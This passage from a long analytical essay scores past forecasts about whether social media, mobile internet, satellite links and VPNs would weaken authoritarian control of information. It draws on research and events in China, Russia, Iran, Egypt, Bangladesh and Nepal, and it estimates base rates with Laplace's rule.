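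The study is a partial answer to Gladwell. Social media did solve a problem for protesters, but marching in a Russian city in 2011 was less dangerous than marching in Tehran. Vladimir Putin still won the presidency three months later, and the state began its national blacklist of websites that year. Durov left VK in 2014, saying he had refused to give the security services data about Ukrainian protesters. According to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson 2026), Freedom House's latest survey of online rights, VK is now one of the state-aligned services that Russia tries to keep running when it cuts off the rest of the internet.

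### What Chinese censors remove and what they add

If governments worry more about crowds than complaints, we would expect censors to treat the two differently. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested this in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, using posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services. They used computers to save millions of posts before censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared.

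Chinese censors were no more likely to delete harsh criticism of leaders and policies than praise. They concentrated on events that had brought people together or might do so, and deleted both critical and supportive posts about them. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation caused a rush to buy it in China. Censors removed posts about the rush even though it was not a protest.

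The method could not detect posts that a website held back before publication, or that people were too nervous to write. The data are also from 2011, before Xi Jinping came to power and tightened the limits on criticism, so a repeat of the study might find much less tolerance.

Pan, Roberts and King also studied the government's own posts. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), they analysed leaked emails from the propaganda office of one district in Jiangxi province, which contained almost 44,000 fabricated posts. Nearly all the writers were government employees, and they hardly ever argued with the state's critics, although many people had assumed that the state paid freelancers to do so. Most of the posts praised China, the party or some national hero, and they came in bursts, often when there was a risk of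 unrest. Scaling up to the whole country gives about 448 million such posts a year, a rough total because it depends heavily on one district. The posts themselves clearly show the writers changing the subject.

In the example of the ten neighbours, the censors delete the photograph of the first marcher, and the propaganda office posts pictures of flowers in its place. The censors let the neighbours keep complaining about the government, as long as nobody finds out who is in the street.

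### Mobile internet and trust in government

The VK study suggests that a social network can increase protest without increasing discontent. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021), a much broader study, found that mobile internet does increase discontent, at least in some countries. The researchers combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup interviews of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, and compared how opinion changed in regions that got 3G early and regions that got it later. They also used lightning as a check, because frequent strikes make mobile networks more expensive to build and so delay them for reasons unrelated to politics.

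Going from no 3G to full coverage lowered confidence in the national government by about six percentage points. People with 3G also became more aware of actual corruption. The drop in confidence appeared only where the government did not censor the internet, and it was larger where the government censored newspapers and television.

This supports one premise of the dictator's dilemma, that uncensored information weakens a government, but it also suggests that a government can largely avoid the damage by censoring. The result covers everything people do on a phone, not just social media, and a six-point drop in confidence is far from a loss of power. In Europe, where voters could act on their disillusionment, they moved from governing parties to populist opponents. Forecasters like Sullivan did not have that outcome in mind either.

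VK users became more supportive of their government, while 3G users around the world became less supportive of theirs. These findings are compatible because the 3G result is an average over many countries, while the VK result comes from a single network in Russia, where government supporters and entertainers were also posting. As with West German television, the effect depends more on what people watch or read than on whether they have access.

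### After the ruler has gone

Forecasters treated several questions as one, including whether social media help to start a protest, whether the protest removes the ruler, and whether the next government stops controlling information. The answers have often differed.

| Protests organised partly on social media | Was the ruler removed? | Information control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2009 | No | Tightened |
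| Tunisia, 2010–11 | Yes | Loosened for about ten years, then tightened |
| Egypt, 2011 | Yes | Loosened for about two years, then tightened |
| Russia, 2011–12 | No | Tightened |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Yes | Loosened, with continuing abuses |
| Nepal, 2025 | Yes | Ban on platforms lifted; too early to say more |
| Iran, January 2026 | No | Tightened |

The table leaves out countries where people complained online and nobody marched, so it says nothing about how often social media lead to protest.

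In early 2011 the unrest spread from Tunisia to other Arab countries, including Egypt, Yemen, Jordan, Algeria, Bahrain and Libya (Lynch, *After Egypt*). Within about a year, the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen had lost power, while those of Jordan, Algeria and Bahrain remained. Libya's ruler fell after a civil war in which NATO aircraft supported the rebels. Lynch also notes the importance of Al Jazeera's coverage of the protests, so even the spread of the unrest cannot be credited to Facebook alone.

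Tunisia had the best outcome. The new authorities stopped most of the old filtering, and the country held several free elections. Then in July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament, and a 2022 decree made spreading "false news" online punishable by up to five years in prison. In Egypt the army removed the elected president in July 2013. Starting in 2017, the government that followed blocked hundreds of websites, and a 2018 law allowed regulators to treat a personal account with more than 5,000 followers as a media outlet.

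### Bangladesh, Nepal and Iran again

Bangladesh is the most encouraging recent case. The student-led protests of 2024 were organised partly on social media, according to Freedom House's *Bangladesh*, and continued while the government cut off mobile internet. The crackdown contributed to the deaths of more than a thousand people before Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled that August. Both the army and the students backed the interim government that replaced her.

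Bangladesh's internet freedom score on Freedom House's 100-point scale rose from 40 to 45 in the first year, according to BSS's *Bangladesh nears India in global internet freedom rankings* (2025). In the year to May 2026, Bangladesh again made the largest gain among the 38 countries that Freedom House still covered. It went a year without an internet shutdown for the first time since 2016. In December 2025 the interim government issued an ordinance that reportedly bans shutdowns, although nobody outside the government has seen the final text.

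The same government used some of its predecessor's methods against Hasina's party, the Awami League. Prosecutors obtained a court ban on sharing her speeches online, and the government kept the party out of the February 2026 election. Mobs burned the offices of the country's two leading independent newspapers in December 2025. By May 2026, more than 280 journalists faced politically motivated charges, most of them over coverage of the uprising that prosecutors considered too favourable to the Awami League. Vesteinsson weighs these events against the gains but still describes Bangladesh as an example of what removing a repressive leader can achieve.

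Wider measures are less favourable. Bangladesh's overall freedom score fell from 45 to 44 in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). Reporters Without Borders ranked it 152nd of 180 countries for press freedom, and the state still controlled all three of its own media outlets, according to State Media Monitor (2026). Online controls have loosened more than the rest of the system, and the party that won in February has only begun to govern.

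Nepal's government accidentally tested the cute cat theory. On 4 September 2025 it ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. TikTok, which had registered, stayed available. Young Nepalis were already angry about videos showing how politicians' children lived. On 8 September police shot dead 19 protesters, and the government lifted the ban that night. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day as crowds set fire to the parliament building.

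The choice of an interim leader is better evidence against Gladwell's argument than the crowds were. Tens of thousands of people used Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to debate who should lead the country, and an online vote there favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She became interim prime minister on 12 September, after talks with the president and the army. Online networks had helped choose a leader as well as gather crowds, but they still needed the president and the army to form a government.

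Blocking popular services does not always have this effect. Russia and Iran both blocked Instagram in 2022, and both governments survived the anger. Iran's government survived a greater threat in January 2026, when protests over the economy, again organised partly through social media, spread across the country. The authorities killed thousands of people (some estimates are as high as 30,000), imprisoned about 50,000 and shut down nearly the whole internet for 20 days. Millions of Iranians could see that others were angry, but the state made protesting so dangerous that most people stayed at home.

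### The scores

Sullivan's prediction is scored on what happened in Iran. The predictions by the Sacramento Bee and Ghonim named no country, so they are scored on what happened in China, Iran and Russia. Gladwell's and Morozov's arguments are rephrased as forecasts. Gladwell's is scored on Tunisia and Egypt, where movements of the kind he doubted removed rulers soon after he wrote.

| Prediction | Kind of claim | After 10 years | After 25 years |
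|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's government can no longer control its people (Sullivan, 2009) | Control | False | Due in 2034 |
| Repressive governments can hardly control information any more (Sacramento Bee, 2009) | Control | False | Due in 2034 |
| Without Twitter, Iranians would not have dared to protest (Pfeifle, 2009) | Comparison with a world that never existed | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |
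| Movements built on weak ties lack what they need to succeed (Gladwell, 2010) | Regime, from a sceptic | Partly true | Due in 2035 |
| To liberate a society, give it the internet (Ghonim, 2011) | Regime | False | Due in 2036 |
| Social media will be a net gain for democracy (Shirky, 2011) | Comparison with a world that never existed | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |
| Governments can turn social media to their own use and keep control (Morozov, 2011) | Control, from a sceptic | True | Due in 2036 |

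Sullivan's prediction may yet be rated "partly true", because Iran's government probably lost control of information for about three years from 2022. The rating for Gladwell's prediction is based on Egypt, where the young protesters had no party ready and lost to organisations that did, and on Tunisia, which was still a democracy in 2020.

Mubarak had already fallen when Ghonim made his forecast, so it has to be judged on what came afterwards. It would score better if it covered only Egypt and the only test were whether Mubarak fell. No one has measured Facebook's part in his fall as carefully as the Russian study measured VK's part in the 2011 protests. Social media's part in the uprisings in Bangladesh and Nepal hasn't been measured that carefully either, so a claim about the regime in either country cannot yet be judged.

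Shirky also argued that governments have only a limited ability to cut communications over large areas or for long periods, because "there can be no modern economy without working phones". In 2026, after the January protests and the start of a war, Iran kept most of its people off the internet for about 88 days.

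## Internet shutdowns and satellite internet

Shirky and many others thought that no government with a modern economy could afford to keep its people offline for long. As satellite internet spread, others predicted that shutdowns would fail because people would reconnect by satellite.

### Why a long shutdown seemed unaffordable

Early on 28 January 2011, three days into the protests against Mubarak, Egypt's main internet providers disconnected the country from the global internet. Many technologists had thought such a shutdown "unthinkable for any country with a major Internet economy", Robertson (2011) reported in *The day part of the Internet died*. Jim Cowie of Renesys, a company that monitored internet traffic, told Robertson that Iran had not gone so far in 2009 because it knew how much its economy depended on the internet.

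*In Egypt, Harsh Internet Tactics Become Double-Edged Sword* (Ide, 2011) reported that most experts expected Egypt's shutdown to be short for the same reason, and the government did restore service after five days. The OECD estimated the direct loss at about $90 million, or roughly 3% of Egypt's economic output over those days. A ruler who expects to be out of office within weeks may find that loss acceptable. Mubarak gained very little from the shutdown, since he resigned nine days after the internet came back.

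While Egypt was still offline, Rash (2011) wrote in *Egyptian Internet Shutdown Batters Economy, Fails to Quell Protests* that the shutdown had shown it was "virtually impossible" to keep people away from the internet. Two weeks later Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, made a more careful version of the argument in her speech *Internet Rights and Wrongs* (2011). She argued that the search engines that bring customers to businesses also bring news to their owners, and that people use the same social networks for family photos and political views. "There isn't an economic internet and a social internet and a political internet," she said. She predicted that governments that tried to keep one and suppress another would face a dictator's dilemma, and that the costs would prove "unsustainable in the long run". She allowed that China and a few others might manage it in the short term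 and perhaps even the medium term.

### How a government turns off the internet

Each network on the internet announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on. If a provider withdraws its announcements, the rest of the internet has no route to its customers. Egypt's providers withdrew theirs one after another in about 20 minutes. A VPN is useless in such a shutdown because it needs a working internet connection.

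Withdrawing routes takes little skill. Craig Labovitz of the security company Arbor Networks guessed that Egyptian officials had phoned about half a dozen people, each of whom changed a line in a router's settings. The shutdown was also easier because the state telephone company's internet provider owned 70% of the country's capacity, according to Radsch (2011). One smaller provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days.

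A government can make exceptions to a shutdown more precisely if it leaves the routes in place and has equipment at the international gateways discard nearly all cross-border traffic. Domestic traffic then keeps flowing, and the operators can let chosen people or companies through. This works only if the state controls all the gateways. Vesteinsson reports that Kyrgyzstan gave itself that control in July 2025, when a presidential decree required every provider to send its international traffic through one state-run company.

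For a protest in one city, officials can order mobile companies to switch off data there. Calls may still go through, and home broadband usually keeps working.

A whitelist makes any of these cuts less expensive by keeping a list of approved services working while everything else is cut off. People could still pay their electricity bills and book trains, but a foreign newspaper would not load. A VPN would fail too, because its server's address is not on the list. With an ordinary filter, which blocks only what its operators have banned, the censors would first have to work out that it was a VPN.

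Whitelists are difficult to build. A bank's app may depend on other companies' servers for maps, login codes or security checks, and if the list omits one of those servers, the app can fail even though the bank is listed. Foreign suppliers are a particular problem, so whitelists work best where companies have already moved their services onto domestic servers.

A working whitelist creates the separate economic internet that Clinton said did not exist. It protects much of everyday commerce, so a government can keep people cut off for longer. The shutdown still does economic harm, because exporters, programmers and researchers need the outside world.

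### Iran's two shutdowns

Iran had spent years preparing the National Information Network, a domestic network that can run while the country is cut off from the rest of the world. Cowie's explanation of Iran's restraint in 2009 therefore applied much less by 2026.

The authorities cut international access on 8 January as protests spread. The shutdown lasted about 20 days by most accounts, but about seven according to New Lines Magazine (2026). The difference may depend on whether the count includes the period when access was only partly restored.

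The second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Access to the global internet fell to roughly 1% of its pre-war level, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks (SBS, 2026). The domestic network still offered a few basic services, along with state-controlled news and messaging. NetBlocks counted 2,093 hours of near-total isolation and called it the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history, according to UPI's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*.

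Some Iranians stayed online throughout the shutdown because the government had given them "white SIM cards", which connect a phone to the unfiltered internet. The law reserves such access for certain professions, including business people, academics and journalists at approved outlets, but hard-line politicians get it too, according to CNTI's *Internet Shutdowns, Press Freedom and the Global Information Crisis* (2026). By May phone companies were also selling "Internet Pro", which cost five times as much as ordinary service and required customers to consent to surveillance. Paid access reduced the economic damage from the shutdown, brought in money and identified the people who most wanted to be online.

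Everyone else had to look for a VPN that still worked, and few could afford one. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) quotes an Iranian who would switch on a VPN for one minute, load as many posts as possible, and switch it off to save data. This person sometimes went four or five days without internet to save up for the next VPN.

Published accounts describe the economic harm but give no dependable total. UPI reported that thousands of people lost their jobs. Mozilla's *Growing darkness* (2026) says the shutdown severely disrupted financial activity and blocked international transactions. Any total would be hard to calculate because the war and a collapsing currency were also damaging the economy.

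The cost did create pressure inside the government. After 60 days the president's office had to defend the shutdown against massive criticism, according to heise's *Welcome back!*. President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered the reopening on 25 May, and connections began to return the next day, although the judiciary tried to block the reopening with a court order. Traffic on 26 May peaked at 40% of the year's highest level, according to Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic. Ten days later, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) concluded that it had not, because connections were extremely slow and many VPNs had become useless or unaffordable. In October, according to Radio Farda, a government spokesperson admitted that officials were deliberately slowing the internet, citing the war and the threat of cyberattacks.

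Iran sustained a long shutdown, contrary to the claim that no modern government can afford one, but the cost probably helped to end it. Sanctions had already cut Iran off from much of the world economy, so it had less foreign business to lose than Turkey or Vietnam would have. A war also made the shutdown easier to justify.

### Russia's list of approved services

Russia began building its whitelist in September 2025 with a "register of socially significant services" that providers must keep running during shutdowns. The register includes state media, the social networks VK and Odnoklassniki, and the state-backed messenger Max. In February 2026 a law let the FSB shut down the internet whenever the president issues a decree.

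The shutdowns have mostly affected mobile data. In November 2025 the authorities restricted it in parts of Ulyanovsk, a region on the Volga, and said the restrictions would last until the war in Ukraine ended. Moscow had a 19-day mobile shutdown in March 2026, and short shutdowns followed across the country around the Victory Day holiday in May. Officials often say they are protecting people from drones. This explanation has some basis, since some drones can navigate or send back pictures over a mobile network. But the shutdowns also give people a reason to move to services that the state can monitor. In July the main mobile companies stopped charging for data used on Max, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

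The whitelist has worked badly at times. During the Victory Day shutdowns, people reported that even whitelisted services would not load. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) describes Russians going back to cash and paper maps, and reports complaints from people who rarely criticise the state, including pro-war reporters and regional governors.

The whitelist also let through some approved sites that carried banned material or advertisements for VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites masked* (2026). Websites often share IP addresses, so approving one site can also give access to others at the same address. In August 2026 the ministry told hosting companies to move approved sites to separate blocks of addresses, a plan that the FSB had already endorsed, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для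 россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). If the companies manage this, the whitelist will be much harder to bypass.

Shutdowns have also become more common worldwide. The digital rights group Access Now and its partners recorded 313 in 52 countries in 2025, a record, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023 (*KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, 2026). These totals include blocks on single platforms such as WhatsApp, and a cut of a few hours counts the same as one of three months. Outsiders can also struggle to tell a shutdown from a fault. When home and mobile connections failed in Moscow and St Petersburg on 23 November 2026, nobody could say why, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026).

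### Starlink and the promise of reconnection

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, uses thousands of satellites a few hundred kilometres up, far lower than television satellites. A user's terminal, a dish about the size of a pizza box, sends data to whichever satellite is overhead. The satellite passes it to a ground station, which can be in another country, so the data can bypass the gateways that the user's government controls.

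In *Satellite Internet Services*, Schwille and Fisher (2021) suggested that satellite internet could revive the dictator's dilemma. They wrote that the terminals would be easy to hide and smuggle, and that users could "cheaply and quickly bypass national controls". They compared smuggling terminals to smuggling typewriters and copiers into eastern Europe in the 1980s.

Musk made the best-known forecast in September 2022, during the Iranian protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in the custody of the morality police. When the US secretary of state announced looser sanctions on communications technology, Musk replied on Twitter, "Activating Starlink …" (Fortune, 2022). He told the Iran analyst Karim Sadjadpour that the Iranian government would probably not support the terminals, "but if anyone can get terminals into Iran, they will work". Within a day, a venture capitalist suggested Musk for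 the Nobel Peace Prize, as Pfeifle had suggested Twitter in 2009.

The Intercept (2022) reported several experts' doubts about using Starlink to get around internet shutdowns. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas who had done consulting work for Starlink, doubted that people could smuggle in enough terminals to matter in the short term. Alp Toker of NetBlocks supported the idea but called it "a solution for the few" until satellites could connect to ordinary phones. Rose Croshier of the Center for Global Development pointed out that a television dish only receives, while a Starlink terminal also transmits, so the authorities can find it. An engineer on the NANOG mailing list (2021), a forum for network operators, had already rated the chance of beating serious censorship this way as "probably low", partly because a terminal must use known frequencies and needs a clear view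 of the sky.

Musk and the sceptics were both partly right. Smugglers got terminals into Iran, and during the January shutdown Starlink was one of the few remaining links to the outside world, although users reported heavy interference. *Iran targets Starlink as ‘tool of war’ with hints of more internet curbs* (2026), an Al Jazeera report carried by the Dominican Republic Post, describes how Iran counters Starlink. The government uses several kinds of jammer and broadcasts false GPS signals, which make new terminals harder to set up. Operators of Iranian apps can see when a user connects from a Starlink address. Police also search for dishes with patrols and drones, and raid sellers. Owning a terminal is punishable by six months to two years in prison, and importing or distributing terminals by up to five years. At least one man accused of having a terminal died after a violent arrest.

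Iranian officials contradict each other about how well they can block Starlink. In October 2026 Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the national cyberspace centre, said that Iran had disabled Starlink terminals in January, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). Days earlier, a deputy communications minister had said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would no longer be able to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. It would not need to do that if its jamming were fully reliable. Digital Impact Lab thinks the threat is mainly meant to discourage people from buying terminals, since a power cut would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, and terminals with batteries might stay online.

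Nobody has a reliable count of the terminals in Iran, or of how many worked through the jamming. Activists have estimated tens of thousands. Even if 100,000 had worked, each would have had to serve about 65 adults a week for the terminals together to reach a tenth of the adult population. People did share connections, but sharing on that scale would have been dangerous for the owners.

Even a few terminals can make a large difference, because one video sent out of a country can reach the whole world. The evidence that left Iran in January was enough to show that the authorities had killed thousands of protesters, but not to establish how many. CNTI cites 7,000 reported deaths with another 11,000 under investigation, and some estimates are much higher. By late May almost no independent information was leaving the country, according to Mozilla, and fake war footage made with AI had partly taken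 its place.

On 19 January 2026, during Iran's first shutdown, the editor of a South African technology site wrote that "the age of easy internet blackouts is ending" (TechCentral, *The internet is slipping beyond authoritarian control*). He used Sullivan's 2009 image of a genie that had left its bottle. Less than six weeks later, Iran began the longest national shutdown on record. But he had expected governments to jam signals and punish users, and his main argument, that shutdowns will become harder as terminals get cheaper and more companies launch satellites, could still prove right.

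### Pressure on the satellite operator

Governments can also pressure the company that owns the satellites. Quartz explains that the company needs a licence to sell its service legally, and that if it wants customers in the Gulf states, it has reason to accept their rules on surveillance and blocked content. The company also knows where its terminals are, so it can switch them off country by country.

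China has the most leverage. Musk, like Murdoch, decided to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. According to The Debrief, he said in 2016 that China could blow up his satellites if they annoyed it, "so probably we shouldn't broadcast there". Starlink does not serve mainland China.

Iran has little leverage over Starlink, which has no legal business there to lose, so it has turned to diplomacy. Since 2023 it has complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, and asked the United States and Norway, which handles some of the network's regulatory filings, to stop the transmissions. In October 2026 it summoned the Norwegian ambassador to protest the lack of action.

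The next hope is that satellites will connect directly to ordinary phones, so users won't need a dish that has to be smuggled in and can be spotted from the air. But such services often use frequencies that governments license to local phone companies, so the satellite operator may again need permission or have to decide to operate without it.

### The scores

Most of the predictions about satellites are not due yet, so the last column gives a provisional mark.

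| Prediction | Kind of claim | After 10 years | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt's shutdown will be short (experts, 2011) | Length of one shutdown | True | True |
| Keeping people off the internet is virtually impossible (Rash, 2011) | Control | False | False |
| Dividing the internet is unsustainable in the long run (Hillary Clinton, 2011) | Control | False | False |
| Satellite terminals will let people bypass national controls (Schwille and Fisher, 2021) | Reach | Due in 2031 | False |
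| Terminals that get into Iran will work (Musk, 2022) | Whether the equipment works | Due in 2032 | Partly true |
| Starlink is a solution for the few (Toker, 2022) | Reach, from a sceptic | Due in 2032 | True |
| The age of easy blackouts is ending (TechCentral, 2026) | Control | Due in 2036 | False |

The ten-year mark for Clinton's prediction is harsh, because she allowed for success in the medium term. The twenty-five-year mark, due in 2036, will be fairer. By then it should be clear whether Russia can keep its banks online while cutting off most of the internet, which it could not do reliably in May 2026.

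Musk said only that the terminals would work, and many did, at least some of the time. His admirers took this as a promise to reconnect a nation of 90 million people, though he had not quite promised that. Toker deserves extra credit for saying what would prove him wrong. If satellites can serve ordinary phones in Iran by 2032, the assessment of his prediction may change.

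## Base rates and how governments adapted

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which the predicted thing happened. Estimating one for state information control requires comparing the scores, deciding what counts as a case, and allowing for how few cases there are.

The table gives the latest clear mark for each prediction. Clinton's reach claim, for example, was false in 2010 and impossible to judge in 2025, so it appears as false. "Hypothetical" marks show how a prediction would have scored if somebody had made it. The table omits predictions that are not yet due and those about other matters, such as whether Starlink terminals would work.

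| Medium and country | Reach (optimists) | Control (optimists) | Regime (optimists) | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortwave, Soviet Union | True (stations' founders); impossible to judge (Arnheim) | False (Arnheim) | False (stations' founders) | Control: true (Orwell) |
| Copiers and fax, Soviet Union | – | Impossible to judge (Shanor, Reagan, Wohlstetter) | Impossible to judge (Reagan) | – |
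| Copiers and fax, China | – | False (Reagan, Wohlstetter) | False (Reagan, Wohlstetter) | – |
| Western television, East Germany | True (hypothetical) | True (hypothetical) | False (hypothetical) | – |
| Satellite television, China | False (Murdoch) | False (Murdoch) | False (Murdoch) | – |
| Satellite television, Iran | True (Murdoch) | False (Murdoch) | False (Murdoch) | – |
| Satellite television, Arab states | True (Murdoch) | Partly true (Murdoch) | False (Murdoch) | – |
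| Internet, China | False (Clinton) | False (Gilmore, Barlow, Clinton) | False (Clinton, Will) | Control: true (Bork, Kalathil and Boas, Goldsmith and Wu) |
| Internet, Iran | – | False (Gilmore) | – | – |
| Internet shutdowns, no country named | – | False (Rash, Hillary Clinton) | – | – |
| VPNs, China | Impossible to judge (hypothetical) | False (Schmidt); impossible to judge (GreatFire) | – | – |
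| VPNs, Iran | True (hypothetical) | Partly true (Schmidt) | – | – |
| VPNs, Russia | True (hypothetical) | False (Schmidt) | – | – |
| Social media, China, Iran and Russia | – | False (Sacramento Bee; Sullivan, for Iran only) | False (Ghonim) | Control: true (Morozov) |
| Social media, Tunisia and Egypt | – | – | – | Regime: partly true (Gladwell) |

### How often each kind of claim came true

The simplest method counts each real forecaster's claim once, however many countries it covered. A claim that can be judged in only one country is scored by its outcome there.

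On that count, one of the optimists' three reach claims was true, one was partly true and one was false. Ten of their 12 control claims were false, and two (Murdoch's and Schmidt's) were partly true. All seven of their regime claims were false.

The sceptics did far better, with five true claims out of five about control and one claim about regimes that was partly true. But this is hardly separate evidence from the optimists' record, because when an optimist and a sceptic disagree about whether China will keep control, the same outcome decides whether each was right. The count also omits the sceptics' worst mistake, Bork's prediction that few Chinese people would get online, because it concerned the growth of the medium.

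The media could have had a political effect even though seven regime claims were false, because a regime claim needs more than impact to come true. *Cold War International Broadcasting* (Johnson and Parta, 2008) reports that participants in the 2004 conference on Western radio agreed it had "an indisputable impact", citing audience surveys, the testimony of communist elites and the scale of the countermeasures, and they may well be right.

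### Turning a small count into a probability

Success may still be possible even after twelve failures in twelve cases. Laplace's rule, a common way to allow for a small sample, estimates the chance that the next case will succeed as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). It gives 1/8, or 12.5%, after no successes in six cases, and 2/8, or 25%, after one. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains that this amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones.

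The rule follows from two assumptions: the cases are independent, and every possible success rate, *p*, is equally likely before any cases are seen. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a run of failures makes high values of *p* less likely. The average of *p*, weighted by the chance of the run at each value, is the integral of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over the same range. The first integral is 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) and the second is 1/(*n* + 1), so the average is 1/(*n* + 2). Zabell (1989) gives the general formula and states both assumptions.

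By the actual counts, 40% of reach claims were true (2 of 5), compared with 7% of control claims (1 of 14) and 11% of regime claims (1 of 9). Counting "partly true" as true raises the share to 60% for reach and 21% for control.

Bringing down a government is surely harder than getting news past it. Regime claims come out as more likely than control claims only because there are fewer of them. With seven cases, the imaginary success still raises the estimate a lot.

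The assumption that all success rates are equally likely also implies a 50% chance of success before the first case. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of forecasting notes, objects that this would have given even odds that the first American president would resign. A forecaster with a lower starting estimate can replace the 2 in the rule with a larger number. If they would have given the first regime claim a 5% chance, or one in 20, they could use 1/(*n* + 20), which gives 1/27, or just under 4%, after seven failures. The 11% estimate therefore depends about as much on the starting assumption as on the record.

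### What counts as a case

Sevilla and Erdil use an imaginary region that has had no earthquakes for ten years to show how the choice of unit can change an estimate. A seismologist who treats the decade as one case gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while a colleague who treats it as ten yearly cases gets 52% from the same data.

The predictions about new media have the same problem. The next table counts them in four ways, with the Laplace estimate in brackets. The last three rows include the hypothetical predictions and treat the Arab states as one country. The second and fourth rows leave out the two shutdown forecasts, which did not name a country.

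| What counts as one case | Reach | Control | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster's claim | 1 of 3 (40%) | 0 of 12 (7%) | 0 of 7 (11%) |
| One medium in one country | 6 of 8 (70%) | 1 of 14 (12.5%) | 0 of 10 (8%) |
| One medium, if it succeeded anywhere | 3 of 4 (67%) | 1 of 6 (25%) | 0 of 5 (14%) |
| One country, if any medium succeeded there | 5 of 6 (75%) | 1 of 6 (25%) | 0 of 6 (12.5%) |

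These rows measure different things. In the last row, each medium is another chance to defeat the same government, so the percentages should be higher. The second row is the closest match for predicting whether a new medium will defeat information control in a particular country.

East Germany is the only success in the control column, and nobody is known to have made that prediction. The table includes it because researchers had already found that nearly everyone there watched West German television. Without the hypothetical cases, the second row for control becomes 0 of 13, with an estimated rate of 7%. If the hypothetical cases stay in and partial successes count, that row becomes 3 of 14, with an estimated rate of 25%, and the rate in the last row rises to 50%.

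The result also depends on how second-hand news is counted. Parta quotes the American researcher Maury Lisann, who pieced together data from Soviet audience studies in 1975. Lisann concluded that issues known mainly through foreign radio reached between 50% and 75% of various population groups, far more than the quarter of adults who listened each week. If that counted as regularly getting blocked information, there would be a good case that shortwave defeated control in the Soviet Union, and the second row for control would be 2 of 14, or 19%. But people who hear of an issue have not necessarily heard much about it, and Lisann's data were limited.

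None of these counts satisfies Zabell's first assumption, because the cases are not independent. China accounts for five of the 14 pairs of medium and country in the control column, and Iran for four. VPNs and social media run on the internet, so a government that controls the internet already has much of what it needs to control the other two. Governments also learn from each other, and some buy the same filter from the same Chinese company. The forecasts are not independent either, because Wohlstetter, Murdoch and Clinton all relied on some version of the dictator's dilemma. If one of them was wrong about it, the others probably were too.

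Dependent cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so they should move the estimate less from its starting point. If the 12 control forecasts are equivalent to only four independent ones, Laplace's rule gives 1/6, or 17%, instead of 7%. Four is a guess, but the equivalent number is certainly below 12.

Sevilla and Erdil's own remedy is to count time instead of cases. If something has not happened in *T* years, their formula puts the chance that it will not happen in the next *t* years at 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). China ordered all international internet traffic through state gateways almost 31 years ago and has not lost control since. The formula gives a 76% chance that it will keep control for another ten years and a 24% chance that it will lose it. They warn that the rule overstates the chance of an unprecedented event when there are good reasons to expect a long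 wait. This probably applies to China, whose government has spent three decades improving its filter.

Plausible estimates for a lasting loss of control therefore run from about 7% to about 25%. The record is too small to narrow the range much further.

### What cross-country studies found

The scores cover a few countries that interested forecasters. In *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, Rød and Weidmann (2015) studied about 80 autocracies from 1993 to 2010 and asked two questions directly relevant to the forecasts.

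One study found that internet use grew faster in autocracies that censored the press more heavily, the opposite of what we would expect if the internet threatened censors. Ten extra points on Freedom House's 100-point measure of press censorship went with internet use growing about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points faster a year, after allowing for income, growth, civil war and lasting differences between countries. That difference is small, but average internet use in the data was only about 5%. The study also tested whether the spread of the internet led to more press censorship and found no sign that it did.

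Rød and Weidmann infer that autocrats expected to benefit from the internet, but their data don't measure what rulers expected. A government might have built networks for economic reasons while confident that it could censor them. Either way, the finding fits poorly with the dictator's dilemma, because the governments that supposedly had the most to lose did not hesitate to build networks.

Rød and Weidmann also tested whether more internet use made a move towards democracy more likely, and found no effect on either of two measures of democracy. Kedzie had found a strong link between email and democracy, but that comparison included democracies, which were already more willing to connect people. Rød and Weidmann avoid part of that problem by looking only at autocracies.

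"No effect" here means the data could not distinguish an effect from chance. One estimate's margin of error is so wide that ten extra percentage points of internet use could have lowered or raised the odds of a democratic shift by nearly 40%. The study rules out the sweeping change that Reagan or Barlow had in mind, but not a moderate effect in either direction. It also stops in 2010, before the Arab uprisings, when average internet use in autocracies was about 20%.

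Their count of political changes from 2006 to 2010 supplies something the forecasts lack, a base rate for autocracies in general.

| Internet use | Countries that moved towards democracy | Countries that moved towards autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 9 | 0 |
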